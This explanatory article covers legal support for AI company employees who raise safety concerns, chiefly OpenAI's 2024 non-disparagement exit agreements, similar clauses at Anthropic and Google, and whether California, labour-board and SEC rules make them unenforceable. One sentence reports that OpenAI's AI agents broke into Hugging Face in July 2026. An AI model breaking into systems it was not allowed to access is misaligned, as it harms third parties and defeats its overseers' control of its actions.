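# Legal support for AI company employees who raise safety concerns, and how the AI safety movement deals with the companies

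## The people, companies and contracts involved

Legal support for AI company employees who raise safety concerns means free or funded legal advice, representation or payment of legal costs for current and former employees of the companies building the most capable AI models. Some of them want to warn a government or the public about a danger. Others object only to the contract their employer wants them to sign when they leave. Lawyers, charities and donors have offered this help since 2024, when news broke that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was pressing departing staff to promise silence or lose shares they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). The help is delicate for the AI safety movement, which has worked alongside these companies for years and now has members who fund or bring legal action against them.

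### AI labs and what their staff can see

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, that develop the most capable AI models. They are commercial employers that guard their methods from rivals and pay their staff partly in shares. Most have their headquarters in California, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, so California law matters more here than any other state's.

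After training and testing a model, a lab often uses it internally before any customer can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists the ways people learn about a product on the market, including user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. A model used only inside a company produces none of these. The employees who test it know what it did, how much time they had, and what management did with the results, while everyone else has to rely on the company's own account, if there is one.

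AI companies tend to disclose little about their work. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The questions and the set of companies changed between the two years, so the averages aren't directly comparable, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored lower than the year before. The researchers also had a finding more relevant to safety, that companies often publish test results with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same gap, and acknowledges that labs sometimes need secrecy to protect their intellectual property.

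Outsiders may also learn of problems late. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), who advocate for whistleblowers, cite the episode in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* as a reason not to rely on a lab's word. The problem is older than AI. A state working group's *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that ExxonMobil's own researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

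The value of an employee's inside view is debatable. Bullock and Arnold hold that the people who built a model are often the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. The California working group considers developers unable to understand their technology fully on their own, and wants outside testers for their numbers, diversity and independence. Both can be right, because employees can give good evidence of what the company did and knew but are less reliable in predicting how dangerous the model will turn out to be.

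### The AI safety movement

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, charities, funders, campaigners and forum communities that works to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the field's formal beginnings to the mid-2010s and traces its ideas to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. It also describes the field's ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and says the field later broadened towards governance and the safety of whole systems. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a hostile account, describes an insular community with its own vocabulary, shared methods and overlapping funders. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues studied the movement's forums,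 forecasting platforms and prize competitions and noted how heavily it relies on trust and reputation. Many of its members work at the labs. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that researchers responsible for safety at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with public warnings in February 2026. People in the movement had long thought such jobs worth taking. Members disagree about how close to the labs the movement should be, and some of them design the labs' safety tests, own shares in the labs and sign contracts with them.

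### Whistleblowers and retaliation

A whistleblower is a person with inside access who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. An engineer who tells her company's board that a colleague faked a safety test is a whistleblower, even if nobody outside ever hears of it. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 well-known cases from 1978 to 2020 in a range of industries. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but more than 80% had gone to an outsider by their last report. At least 87% appeared to have a moral motive, often alongside other motives.

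Beri and Baker's sample leans towards people who became famous and whose reports had some effect. Only 13% of them reported anonymously, which Beri and Baker attribute to how they chose their cases. Anonymous reporting may well be more common in the AI industry. *ai and tech whistleblowers stories*, a collection from the whistleblower support group AIWI, includes summaries of 16 anonymous cases from a single year at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

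Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or other punishment for raising a concern. For example, a lab retaliates if it moves a tester to a dead-end job because she complained to a regulator. The U.S. Department of Labor counts any action that "would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern", but only if a statute protects what the employee did. Lawyers call a report with that protection a protected disclosure. If no statute protects a report, an employer can retaliate in the everyday sense without breaking the law.

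Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied suffered retaliation (the range allows for cases with missing information), and whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half. Retaliation is hard to prove because the employer usually has a different explanation. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, the company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said it had punished them for speaking up about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

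### What employees sign

Labs typically ask employees to sign these contracts when they join and when they leave, and it is easy to lose track of which promise was made at which time.

The first contract is usually a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), in which the employee promises not to reveal specified information learned at work. A researcher who has signed one is not allowed to post her team's unpublished test results online, for example. The promise normally outlasts the job, so refusing to sign anything on her last day does not release her from it.

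A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and based on public facts. A former employee could break it by sharing a newspaper article about the company with the comment that its latest release was careless. A confidentiality agreement would still leave them free to repeat what is already public. The U.S. *Speak Out Act* of 2022, which limited the use of both kinds of clause in sexual harassment and assault disputes, defines them separately. Under the Act, a nondisclosure clause concerns revealing or discussing conduct or information, while a nondisparagement clause concerns making a "negative statement" about the other party.

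Vested equity is a share in the company that the employee has already earned and would normally keep after leaving. Holloway's *Definition of vesting*, part of a guide to pay in shares, describes a very common schedule in which the employee earns nothing for the first 12 months, a quarter of the grant at the twelfth month, and then one forty-eighth each month until the end of the fourth year. An engineer granted 4,800 shares would own none after 11 months, 1,200 after a year, and 100 more for each further month she stayed, up to four years.

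A general release is a contract in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer. Someone who signs one generally cannot sue later over a bonus the company wrongly withheld the year before. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, explains in *Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements* that the employer must give "consideration" in return, meaning something of value to which the employee is not already entitled. Severance pay would qualify, but wages for holiday the employee has already earned would not.

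An exit agreement is a contract that a company asks a departing employee to sign, and it often contains several of these promises. For example, a lab might offer an engineer three months' pay for signing a general release and a non-disparagement clause. The EEOC calls this a severance agreement, and there is nothing inherently wrong with one. OpenAI's version became a scandal in 2024 because employees who refused to sign could lose vested equity, not just a parting bonus.

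### One employee, three situations

Suppose an employee named Ruth has spent 30 months at an AI lab testing whether new models would help someone break into computer networks. She was granted 4,800 shares on the usual four-year schedule, so she has earned 3,000 and would give up the rest by leaving. At $200 a share, her 3,000 shares are worth $600,000. She signed a confidentiality agreement on her first day.

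Ruth is worried about the testing of the lab's newest model, partly because of public documents. The lab promises in its safety policy that outside experts will examine every major model before release, but its report on this one mentions no outside experts. She is also worried because of secret information. Management cut her team's testing time from six weeks to nine days, and the safeguards failed in a third of the trials the team managed to run.

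On her last day, the lab gives her an exit agreement with a general release and a lifelong non-disparagement clause. If she does not sign it within a week, she loses the 3,000 shares.

Ruth may dispute the terms, arguing that the shares are already hers and that the lab has no right to make her promise silence to keep them. This claim concerns contracts and property. A court would want to know what the share plan allowed the company to do, whether the lab was offering her anything she did not already own, and whether she had a real chance to consider the agreement and take advice. It would not need to hear about computer networks. Ruth could make this argument and win even if the model were perfectly safe and she had no intention of criticising anyone.

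She may instead criticise the company using public facts, for example in an article where she compares the safety policy with the report and asks where the outside experts were. She reveals nothing secret, so the confidentiality agreement doesn't stop her. If she refused to sign the exit agreement, she is about as free as any other critic and mainly has to make sure that what she writes is true. If she signed it, the article probably breaks the non-disparagement clause, and the legal question is whether a court would enforce that clause. The constitutional right to free speech helps her less than she might expect, because it restrains the government and her opponent is a private company. LawAI explains that American law generally lets adults sign away their rights unless the contract would violate some important public policy. Even an unenforceable clause can keep her quiet, because she would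 have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether it is enforceable.

Or she may disclose confidential information: the nine days and the failed trials. What she did with the exit agreement then hardly matters, because the promise she made on her first day covers these facts. Trade secret law may cover them too. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that the company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A person who wrongly reveals one can be sued or even criminally charged. Whether some law excuses or protects the disclosure depends a good deal on whom she tells, since the law treats telling a government official very differently from telling a newspaper. It also depends on what she reports. Bullock and Arnold imagine a lab rather like Ruth's that misstates the results of its cyberattack tests under pressure to release, and conclude that it is highly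 uncertain whether the lab has done anything illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that an employee who reasonably fears a grave danger should not have to identify a broken law before she alerts the government.

LawAI points out that if the law protected anything an employee revealed about an advanced model, a rival could obtain a lab's secrets by hiring the people who knew them, and public details of a dangerous capability could help someone reproduce it. These reasons for limiting protection don't apply to Ruth's dispute over her shares or to an article based on public documents.

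She could move from one situation into another within a paragraph of her article. If she writes that nobody who had seen the test results would have released the model, she gives no figures but tells readers that unpublished results exist and are bad. The lab's lawyers would call that a disclosure. If she signs, she keeps $600,000 but puts the article at risk, while if she refuses, she can still publish the article but may lose the money. Either way, she can't disclose the test results unless some law protects her.

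Ruth would want to know how OpenAI's agreements kept people in her position silent, and whether a court would have enforced them. She would also want to know which warnings the law protects, what a lawyer can do for her and who would pay. Donors have to ask whether legal support is a good use of their money and what employees' legal actions have changed so far. The AI safety movement has to ask whether supporting people like Ruth makes it an opponent of the labs, and whether it could have supported them earlier.

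## How OpenAI's exit agreements kept former employees silent

Before May 2024, people who had left OpenAI said very little about it in public, and outsiders did not know why. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), a report for the news site Vox, explained much of this silence. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity that was often worth millions of dollars. Those who made the promise also had to keep it secret.

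### What employees agreed to, and when

OpenAI paid its staff partly in Profit Participation Units, which are claims on the company's profits that take the place of ordinary shares. Many employees earned more in units than in salary. The papers they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving. If they didn't, OpenAI could cancel their units, including the vested ones.

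This line was easy to overlook. On her first day, an employee like Ruth would have taken it to mean an ordinary waiver of legal claims. The onboarding papers did not spell out the terms, which employees saw only after they resigned, when OpenAI gave them the document to sign.

The exit agreement went far beyond a waiver. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum popular in the AI safety movement, quotes its main clauses. The employee promised for life not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to anyone else in a manner calculated to harm its reputation. Another clause barred the employee from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, founders, suppliers and investors. The employee also agreed to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", and Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's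 existence would violate it. Anyone who broke the confidentiality or non-disparagement terms was liable for any damages OpenAI might incur, with no upper limit.

OpenAI kept financial leverage even over people who signed. They could sell their units only at tender offers, sales that OpenAI organised about once a year, and OpenAI could decide who took part. A former engineer who had signed and kept every promise might still worry that OpenAI would exclude her from the next sale over one awkward interview, leaving her with units that were valuable on paper but that she couldn't turn into money.

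The secrecy clause kept the rest of the arrangement in place. Current employees couldn't learn from former colleagues what they would one day have to sign, and by the time they found out, much of their wealth might be in units. The clause also meant that outsiders couldn't tell a former employee who had signed from one who had no complaints.

Some people reported having sixty days to decide whether to sign the release and others only a week, because there were two deadlines. The sixty-day deadline came from the joining papers, and OpenAI repeated it in a letter to people who were leaving. The release itself could set a shorter one. In a second report that May, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, Vox described two cases in which the termination papers expired after seven days. That left little time to find a lawyer and get advice on a long contract about an unusual kind of equity.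 It is unclear whether OpenAI would have issued new papers to someone who let the first set expire but came back within the sixty days.

By 2017, when it was still purely a nonprofit, OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise silence. The threat to their equity came later. One person who worked there that year recalled in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that they had no equity, so their exit agreement contained no threat to take any away. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told staff that the provision on vested units dated from 2019.

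### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mainly forecasting how AI would develop. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he announced his resignation in April 2024, having come to believe that the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more powerful models. He did not mention the exit agreement at first, but on 11 May he confirmed in a LessWrong comment that he had refused to sign it and that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth.

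In reply to another user, Kokotajlo explained that the total included the units, so they made up at least 85% of what the family would have had. News outlets valued the units at between $1.7 million and $2 million. At the lower figure, the family would have had about $2 million with the units and no more than $300,000 without them. Kokotajlo said it was unclear how to value them.

He wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI in future, though he had no particular revelation in mind, wasn't yet sure what he would say, and was a little scared of media attention. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him, so he had risked most of his family's wealth only for the right to express opinions and discuss public facts. Some forum members proposed raising money to compensate him.

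Kokotajlo was unusual in refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement with so much money at stake and then telling people about it. At least three other former employees later disclosed that they were not under the agreement either, because they had declined it or because OpenAI had never offered it to them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom AIWI quote, was therefore roughly right but overstated the case when he wrote that nobody had known about the agreements because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and then could not talk.

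### OpenAI's retreat

Piper published the first report on 17 May and referred to Kokotajlo's disclosure. She later recalled that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was already fixing its exit paperwork. He also apologised, saying of the threat, "I did not know this was happening and I should have", as Gizmodo quoted him. Business Insider quoted his post alongside an employment lawyer's view that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

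The leaked documents cast doubt on what OpenAI's leaders said they had known. Vox published company papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem only about a month earlier, and he accepted the blame for how long it had lasted. Yet he had signed a separation letter stating in plain language that departing employees had to sign a release within sixty days to keep their vested units. The evidence against Altman is weaker, since chief executives sign many long documents they haven't read closely. But in April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge for permission to comment on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), and one of them, Todor Markov, said in a declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew.

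OpenAI then wrote to current and former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo could keep his. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the ones they had signed, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

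The individual letters differed. In one version quoted on LessWrong, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". This covers the whole agreement, including the secrecy clause, but only states what OpenAI intends to do. In another, OpenAI wrote that it was "releasing" the person from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision (non-solicitation is a promise not to poach staff or business). This sounds more final, but it covers only those two clauses and leaves the secrecy clause unchanged.

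After receiving the second version, the person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 wanted to announce the release, but noticed that the secrecy clause still forbade any mention of the original promise. The former employee asked OpenAI for permission and got it. Anyone equally careful who didn't think to ask would have stayed quiet.

Another recipient wondered whether the email had any legal force, because the original agreement required both sides to sign any change to its terms.

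### The canaries list

With so few people able or willing to talk, two LessWrong users, one of them the researcher Adam Scholl, tried to work out who might still be under the agreement. They compiled a list of former OpenAI staff, partly from an existing database, and asked anyone on it who was free of the agreement to comment or email so that they could update the entry. They named the idea after warrant canaries, which are notices that an internet company has never received a secret government order for its customers' data. If the company does receive one, it can take the notice down, and customers can infer the order without being told about it.

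*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reported that over 500 people might have signed the agreements, and that only five had publicly said OpenAI had released them. Some people on its list worked in AI policy or safety testing, including at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. It argued that people in such jobs could hardly be trusted to judge AI companies if they had made a secret promise not to criticise one.

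The 500 are known former staff, some of whom turned out never to have signed. The compilers removed three prominent people from their list of senior officials for that reason. Piper, who joined the discussion under the post, was confident that OpenAI had released nearly everyone, not just five people. Around half a dozen former employees who had talked to Piper before the retreat all reported afterwards that OpenAI had released them, and they had nothing obvious in common that would explain special treatment. Many other former employees confirmed that they had been released too. Apart from people with mutual clauses, Piper knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email. People who had signed earlier did not always get one, but could get a release by writing to OpenAI's human resources department.

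Piper's evidence on this point is better than the list's, although it comes from people willing to speak to a journalist. The exception for mutual clauses is more worrying because it probably applied to very senior people. Piper named Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and thought Anthropic's leaders, several of whom came from OpenAI, were probably in the same position.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the agreement and still had a financial interest in the company, objected to the post's claim that signatories must avoid any action that might damage OpenAI's finances or make it less valuable. Under that reading, a government official who helped write a strict regulation could be in breach. Hilton thought this reading was wildly wrong and that the non-interference clause was there to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. The compilers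 replied that lawyers often use "interference" for anything that disrupts a business, but they added Hilton's objection to the post and admitted that they might be wrong.

Hilton's reading fits the quoted text better. The clause names particular relationships, such as those with suppliers and investors, and does not mention the value of the company. But a ban on disparaging statements immediately follows it, and read literally, that ban could cover a harsh published evaluation of an OpenAI model. Hilton agreed that OpenAI had behaved very badly in issuing these agreements so widely and in secret, but doubted that officials had felt constrained in their work and wanted evidence before anyone accused them of a breach of trust. One of the compilers answered that such evidence would be almost impossible to get, because someone obeying the clause looks the same as someone with nothing critical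 to say.

### Other reasons to stay quiet

Beth Barnes left OpenAI and went on to lead METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. She had signed the release and received one of the later emails. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. It had not occurred to her that OpenAI might take back her equity or stop her from selling it, and she had sold it all in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest. She had also assumed that the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism. If the agreement influenced her at all, it was because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word, so that labs would trust METR with confidential information.

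Barnes did think that she and many other researchers had held back criticism of the labs, but she gave three bigger reasons for it. The first was the ordinary confidentiality agreement, which already covers whatever people observed inside a company. The second was the labs' informal power. A lab can become less keen to collaborate with critics, make life harder for their colleagues, or spread false stories about them among its own staff. The third was that many researchers prefer to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

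Her comment counts against the idea that one clause silenced 500 people. But her case is unusual, because METR depends on labs for access to their models, which gives the labs more informal power over it than over most former employees. Kokotajlo, however, clearly believed his equity was at risk and acted on that belief. The clause probably mattered most to people who had read it closely and still had units to sell.

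Events after OpenAI's retreat support Barnes's first reason. In June 2024, after the company had promised to drop the clause, Kokotajlo and others published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the accompanying charges were thin. In the press coverage, Kokotajlo made one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested this was because the signatories were still bound by the agreements they had accepted as a condition of working at OpenAI. They could call the company reckless, but much of the evidence they might have offered was confidential.

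### Anthropic and Google

Unlike its threat to vested equity, OpenAI's non-disparagement clause was not exceptional. In July 2024 LessWrong users discussed reports that Anthropic, which several former OpenAI employees had founded as a more safety-minded company, had put similar non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. One Anthropic employee replied that their own contract had no such terms. Another user pointed out that this proved little, because current OpenAI employees hadn't seen their exit papers either.

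Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, then confirmed the practice. According to AIWI, the company had been removing such terms from its standard agreements since 1 June 2024, about two weeks after Piper's first report. Former employees who had signed were free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone raising safety concerns. There is no sign that Anthropic had threatened to cancel vested equity, a large difference from OpenAI. But some of its former staff had also promised not to criticise it, and the public found out only after the OpenAI scandal.

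Google's clause became public two years later, after Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, in October 2026. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, emphasised that she left over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel, not because she feared AI would escape human control. She had signed a lifelong non-disparagement agreement but spoke to the press anyway. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, she had always been prepared for Google to fire her for her activism, but said that "being sued by Google is different".

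Her colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found the same clause. The Washington Post broke the story on 3 November 2026 after seeing one contract and interviewing two employees. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many staff had agreed to the clause as a condition of being hired, and that dozens joined an internal discussion in which some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. They asked Google to remove the clause so they could warn the public about the risks of AI.

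Much of the coverage was unclear about what they were asking for. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, for example, called the clause an NDA. Removing it would let researchers criticise Google in public, but they would still be bound to keep its secrets.

A Google spokesperson told the Post, "We’ve always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", and an executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Google also removed the restriction on former employees from its contracts for new hires. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that the company left existing contracts unchanged.

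A verbal assurance did not satisfy staff, who wanted the clause removed from the contracts they had already signed. One anonymous employee reasoned that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". Liguori was more hopeful, telling Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026) that the limits employees perceive are not always the real ones. Most employees would need a lawyer to tell them what the real limits are.

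Outsiders had little chance of spotting Google's clause in advance. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on whether they have made clear that their agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. In January 2026, according to AIWI, Anthropic scored ten out of ten, OpenAI and Google seven, and Meta and xAI zero. Google received its seven while some of its British staff were under a lifelong ban on criticising it. It is not known how many of them had signed the clause, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

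## Whether such agreements can be enforced

OpenAI dropped its standard non-disparagement clause within a week of the first news report, so no court seems to have ruled on it. Whether such clauses can be enforced still matters to people who signed similar ones at other labs, and to former OpenAI staff whose clauses were mutual, because the company's promise to release former employees did not cover them.

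### The contract argument

On 18 May 2024, the day after Piper's first report, a lawyer writing as Vilfredo's Ghost (2024) posted *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular in the AI safety movement. The lawyer thought the agreement was "completely unenforceable", with two caveats.

The argument starts from the rule that a contract needs a "meeting of the minds", which means both sides must accept the same terms. If one side later wants to add a term, it has to give something in return. Employers can usually do this easily because most American employees work "at will". The employer can tell them to accept new terms or leave, and being allowed to stay counts as what they get in return. Vested equity is different because the employee already has a right to it, so a company that offers to let her keep it is offering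 her nothing new.

OpenAI could answer that its onboarding documents had always made the units conditional on signing a general release. The lawyer responded that signing a general release ordinarily means giving up legal claims, not accepting a lifelong ban on criticism, so OpenAI would have to pay separately for an employee's silence.

If this is right, Ruth can send her lab a plain release of claims, keep her 3,000 shares and publish her article. The lawyer was much less hopeful about people who had already signed, which seems more pessimistic than the argument requires. A signature shows that the employee accepted the terms, but the company would still have to show what it gave her in return.

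The lawyer knew OpenAI's contracts only from press reports, was not licensed to practise in California or Delaware, and had not researched either state's law. The two caveats were guesses about the contracts' contents. The first was that the employment contract might define "general release" more broadly than usual. Contracts are allowed to do this, and the law presumes that people have read what they sign. Employees can sometimes escape a contract they had no realistic chance to negotiate, but the lawyer suspected that most OpenAI staff had too much bargaining power for that. The second caveat was that OpenAI might offer something extra in return, such as a promise not to disparage the employee. The two sides' promises don't have to be equal in value, so even a small one could be enough to make the agreement enforceable.

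### What OpenAI's paperwork shows

These guesses can be checked against the general release that OpenAI (2024) gave one departing employee. It lists a single benefit for the employee, who "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". It includes no severance pay and no promise by OpenAI not to criticize the employee. This is close to what the lawyer assumed. OpenAI could still argue that the new benefit was the "mutual covenants and promises" mentioned in the opening words, or the arbitration clause, which binds both sides.

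The meaning of "general release" is harder to settle, because any special definition would be in the earlier agreements that granted the units. But the letter that came with the release describes what those agreements require as "a release of claims agreement", which is the ordinary, narrow meaning of the term, so it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue later that the phrase had always included a ban on criticism.

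The argument looks good for someone who signed this version, but weaker for people with mutual clauses, who got a promise in return. It is weaker still at other labs. Anthropic put its clause in severance agreements, and severance pay is normally a new benefit. Many Google staff accepted theirs as a condition of being hired, so they got a job in return. Staff at these two companies need a statute that overrides the contract, and Google staff in Britain would need a British one. The American rules are narrower than the contract argument but do not depend on what the company gave in return.

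### California's rule on unlawful acts

The most useful statute for most lab employees is section 12964.5 of California's Government Code, which took its present form from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 331* (2021). Under this section, an exit agreement may not prohibit an employee from disclosing information about unlawful acts in the workplace. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law, not proof. The section covers current and former employees and has no exception for managers. A copy of the California Government Code's *§ 12964.5* from April 2026 shows no amendment since 2021.

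This would protect Ruth if she had good grounds to write that her lab had broken the law, but not if she wrote only that its latest release was reckless. A drafting requirement in the same section might help her more. If a non-disparagement clause restricts what an employee can disclose about workplace conditions, it must state that she may still discuss conduct she has reason to believe is unlawful, or the clause is unenforceable.

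OpenAI's release has no such sentence. But it allows disclosures about sexual harassment, complaints to government agencies and the exercise of rights that an employee can't sign away, and the company could argue that these exceptions have much the same effect. If that argument failed, a court might strike down the whole non-disparagement clause, even as it applied to criticism unrelated to illegality. A more cautious judge might strike it down only as it applied to statements about unlawful acts.

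Either way, the rest of the document would probably remain valid. The section expressly permits a general release that is otherwise lawful, and OpenAI's paperwork provides that if one term is invalid, the others still apply. A former employee could therefore regain her freedom to criticise the company but still be unable to sue it. The claims she gave up include those for past retaliation and whistleblowing, except any that the law does not let her waive.

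The section also requires the employer to tell her that she may consult a lawyer and to give her a reasonable time to do so, at least five business days. OpenAI's seven-day deadline just meets this minimum in an ordinary week but falls short if there is a public holiday.

### The labor board's decision

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) is the federal agency that protects employees' right to act together over pay and working conditions. Its decision 372 NLRB No. 58, *McLaren Macomb* (2023), concerned a Michigan hospital that permanently furloughed 11 workers in June 2020. The hospital offered them severance pay if they promised not to disparage it or reveal the agreement's terms, and all 11 signed. The Board held that merely offering such an agreement is unlawful if its wording has a reasonable tendency to interfere with employees' rights. It overruled two 2020 decisions that had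 looked at the circumstances of the offer and ignored the wording.

These rights belong to non-supervisory employees, whether or not they have a union, as the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) explains. At a lab, that would include an engineer who manages nobody but probably not the head of a safety team who hires and disciplines its members. Protection also depends on the subject of the criticism. Ruth's complaint about her team's shortened testing time is partly about working conditions, but a warning that AI might cause human extinction is much harder to describe that way. OpenAI's release, unlike the hospital's clauses, exempts employees' joint action under labour law, so the Board would have to decide whether that exemption was enough.

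The decision still applied in 2026, but it may not last. A federal appeals court enforced the order against the hospital in September 2024 without ruling on the Board's general standard (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *McLaren Macomb v. NLRB*). In April 2026 the Board applied the decision to another employer's severance agreements. Two of the three members would be open to reconsidering it, according to the NLRB (2026) summary of that case.

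In August the Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, listed *McLaren Macomb* among the precedents she was challenging. She has asked the Board to overrule it in a case called Valley Radiology, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026). The Board's enlarged Republican majority has since begun reversing precedents. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the first one it reversed concerned workers' outbursts.

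### The securities rule and the 2024 complaint

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, provides that no person may "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible securities violation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to prevent such a report breaks the rule. The rule has no exception for supervisors, and because it binds any "person", it isn't limited to companies listed on a stock exchange. The lawyer Bishop remarked in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?* that it could seemingly apply to anyone.

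The rule protects only reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law. If Ruth's lab told investors that outside experts had tested a model when none had, she could report that to the SEC regardless of any agreement she had signed. The rule would not protect her if she told a newspaper.

In July 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers used this rule against OpenAI. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July in support of a formal complaint, and the Washington Post obtained the letter from a source in Congress. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

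- The non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to waive the payments Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current employees about the violations and their right to report.

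The 2024 release supports the allegation about rewards better than the one about consent. It requires an employee to get written consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer before disclosing proprietary information, but another paragraph says that nothing in the document stops her from giving information to a state or federal agency. The allegation about consent would therefore be hard to prove from this version alone, though the complaint may have relied on other agreements. On rewards, the release has the employee waive "any further monetary or other recovery from OpenAI" for taking part in a government investigation. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a successful case if the penalties exceed $1 million. OpenAI could argue that the waiver doesn't cover this reward because the SEC pays it.

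No result of the complaint is publicly known, but a later case suggests what one might look like. In May 2026 the SEC fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that let former staff assist investigations but made them give up any award. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports that 148 people had signed and that the penalty was $148,000, much less than many earlier fines for similar violations. At $1,000 a contract, 500 OpenAI agreements would cost the company $500,000, less than Ruth's shares are worth. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) also found that the SEC had made enforcement of the rule a lower priority. The rule still gives an employee a good answer if a lab tries to stop her from going to the SEC, but a large fine looks unlikely for now.

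### Immunity for revealing trade secrets

Confidential test results might be trade secrets, but the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people who disclose them some protection. Employees, contractors and consultants are immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal.

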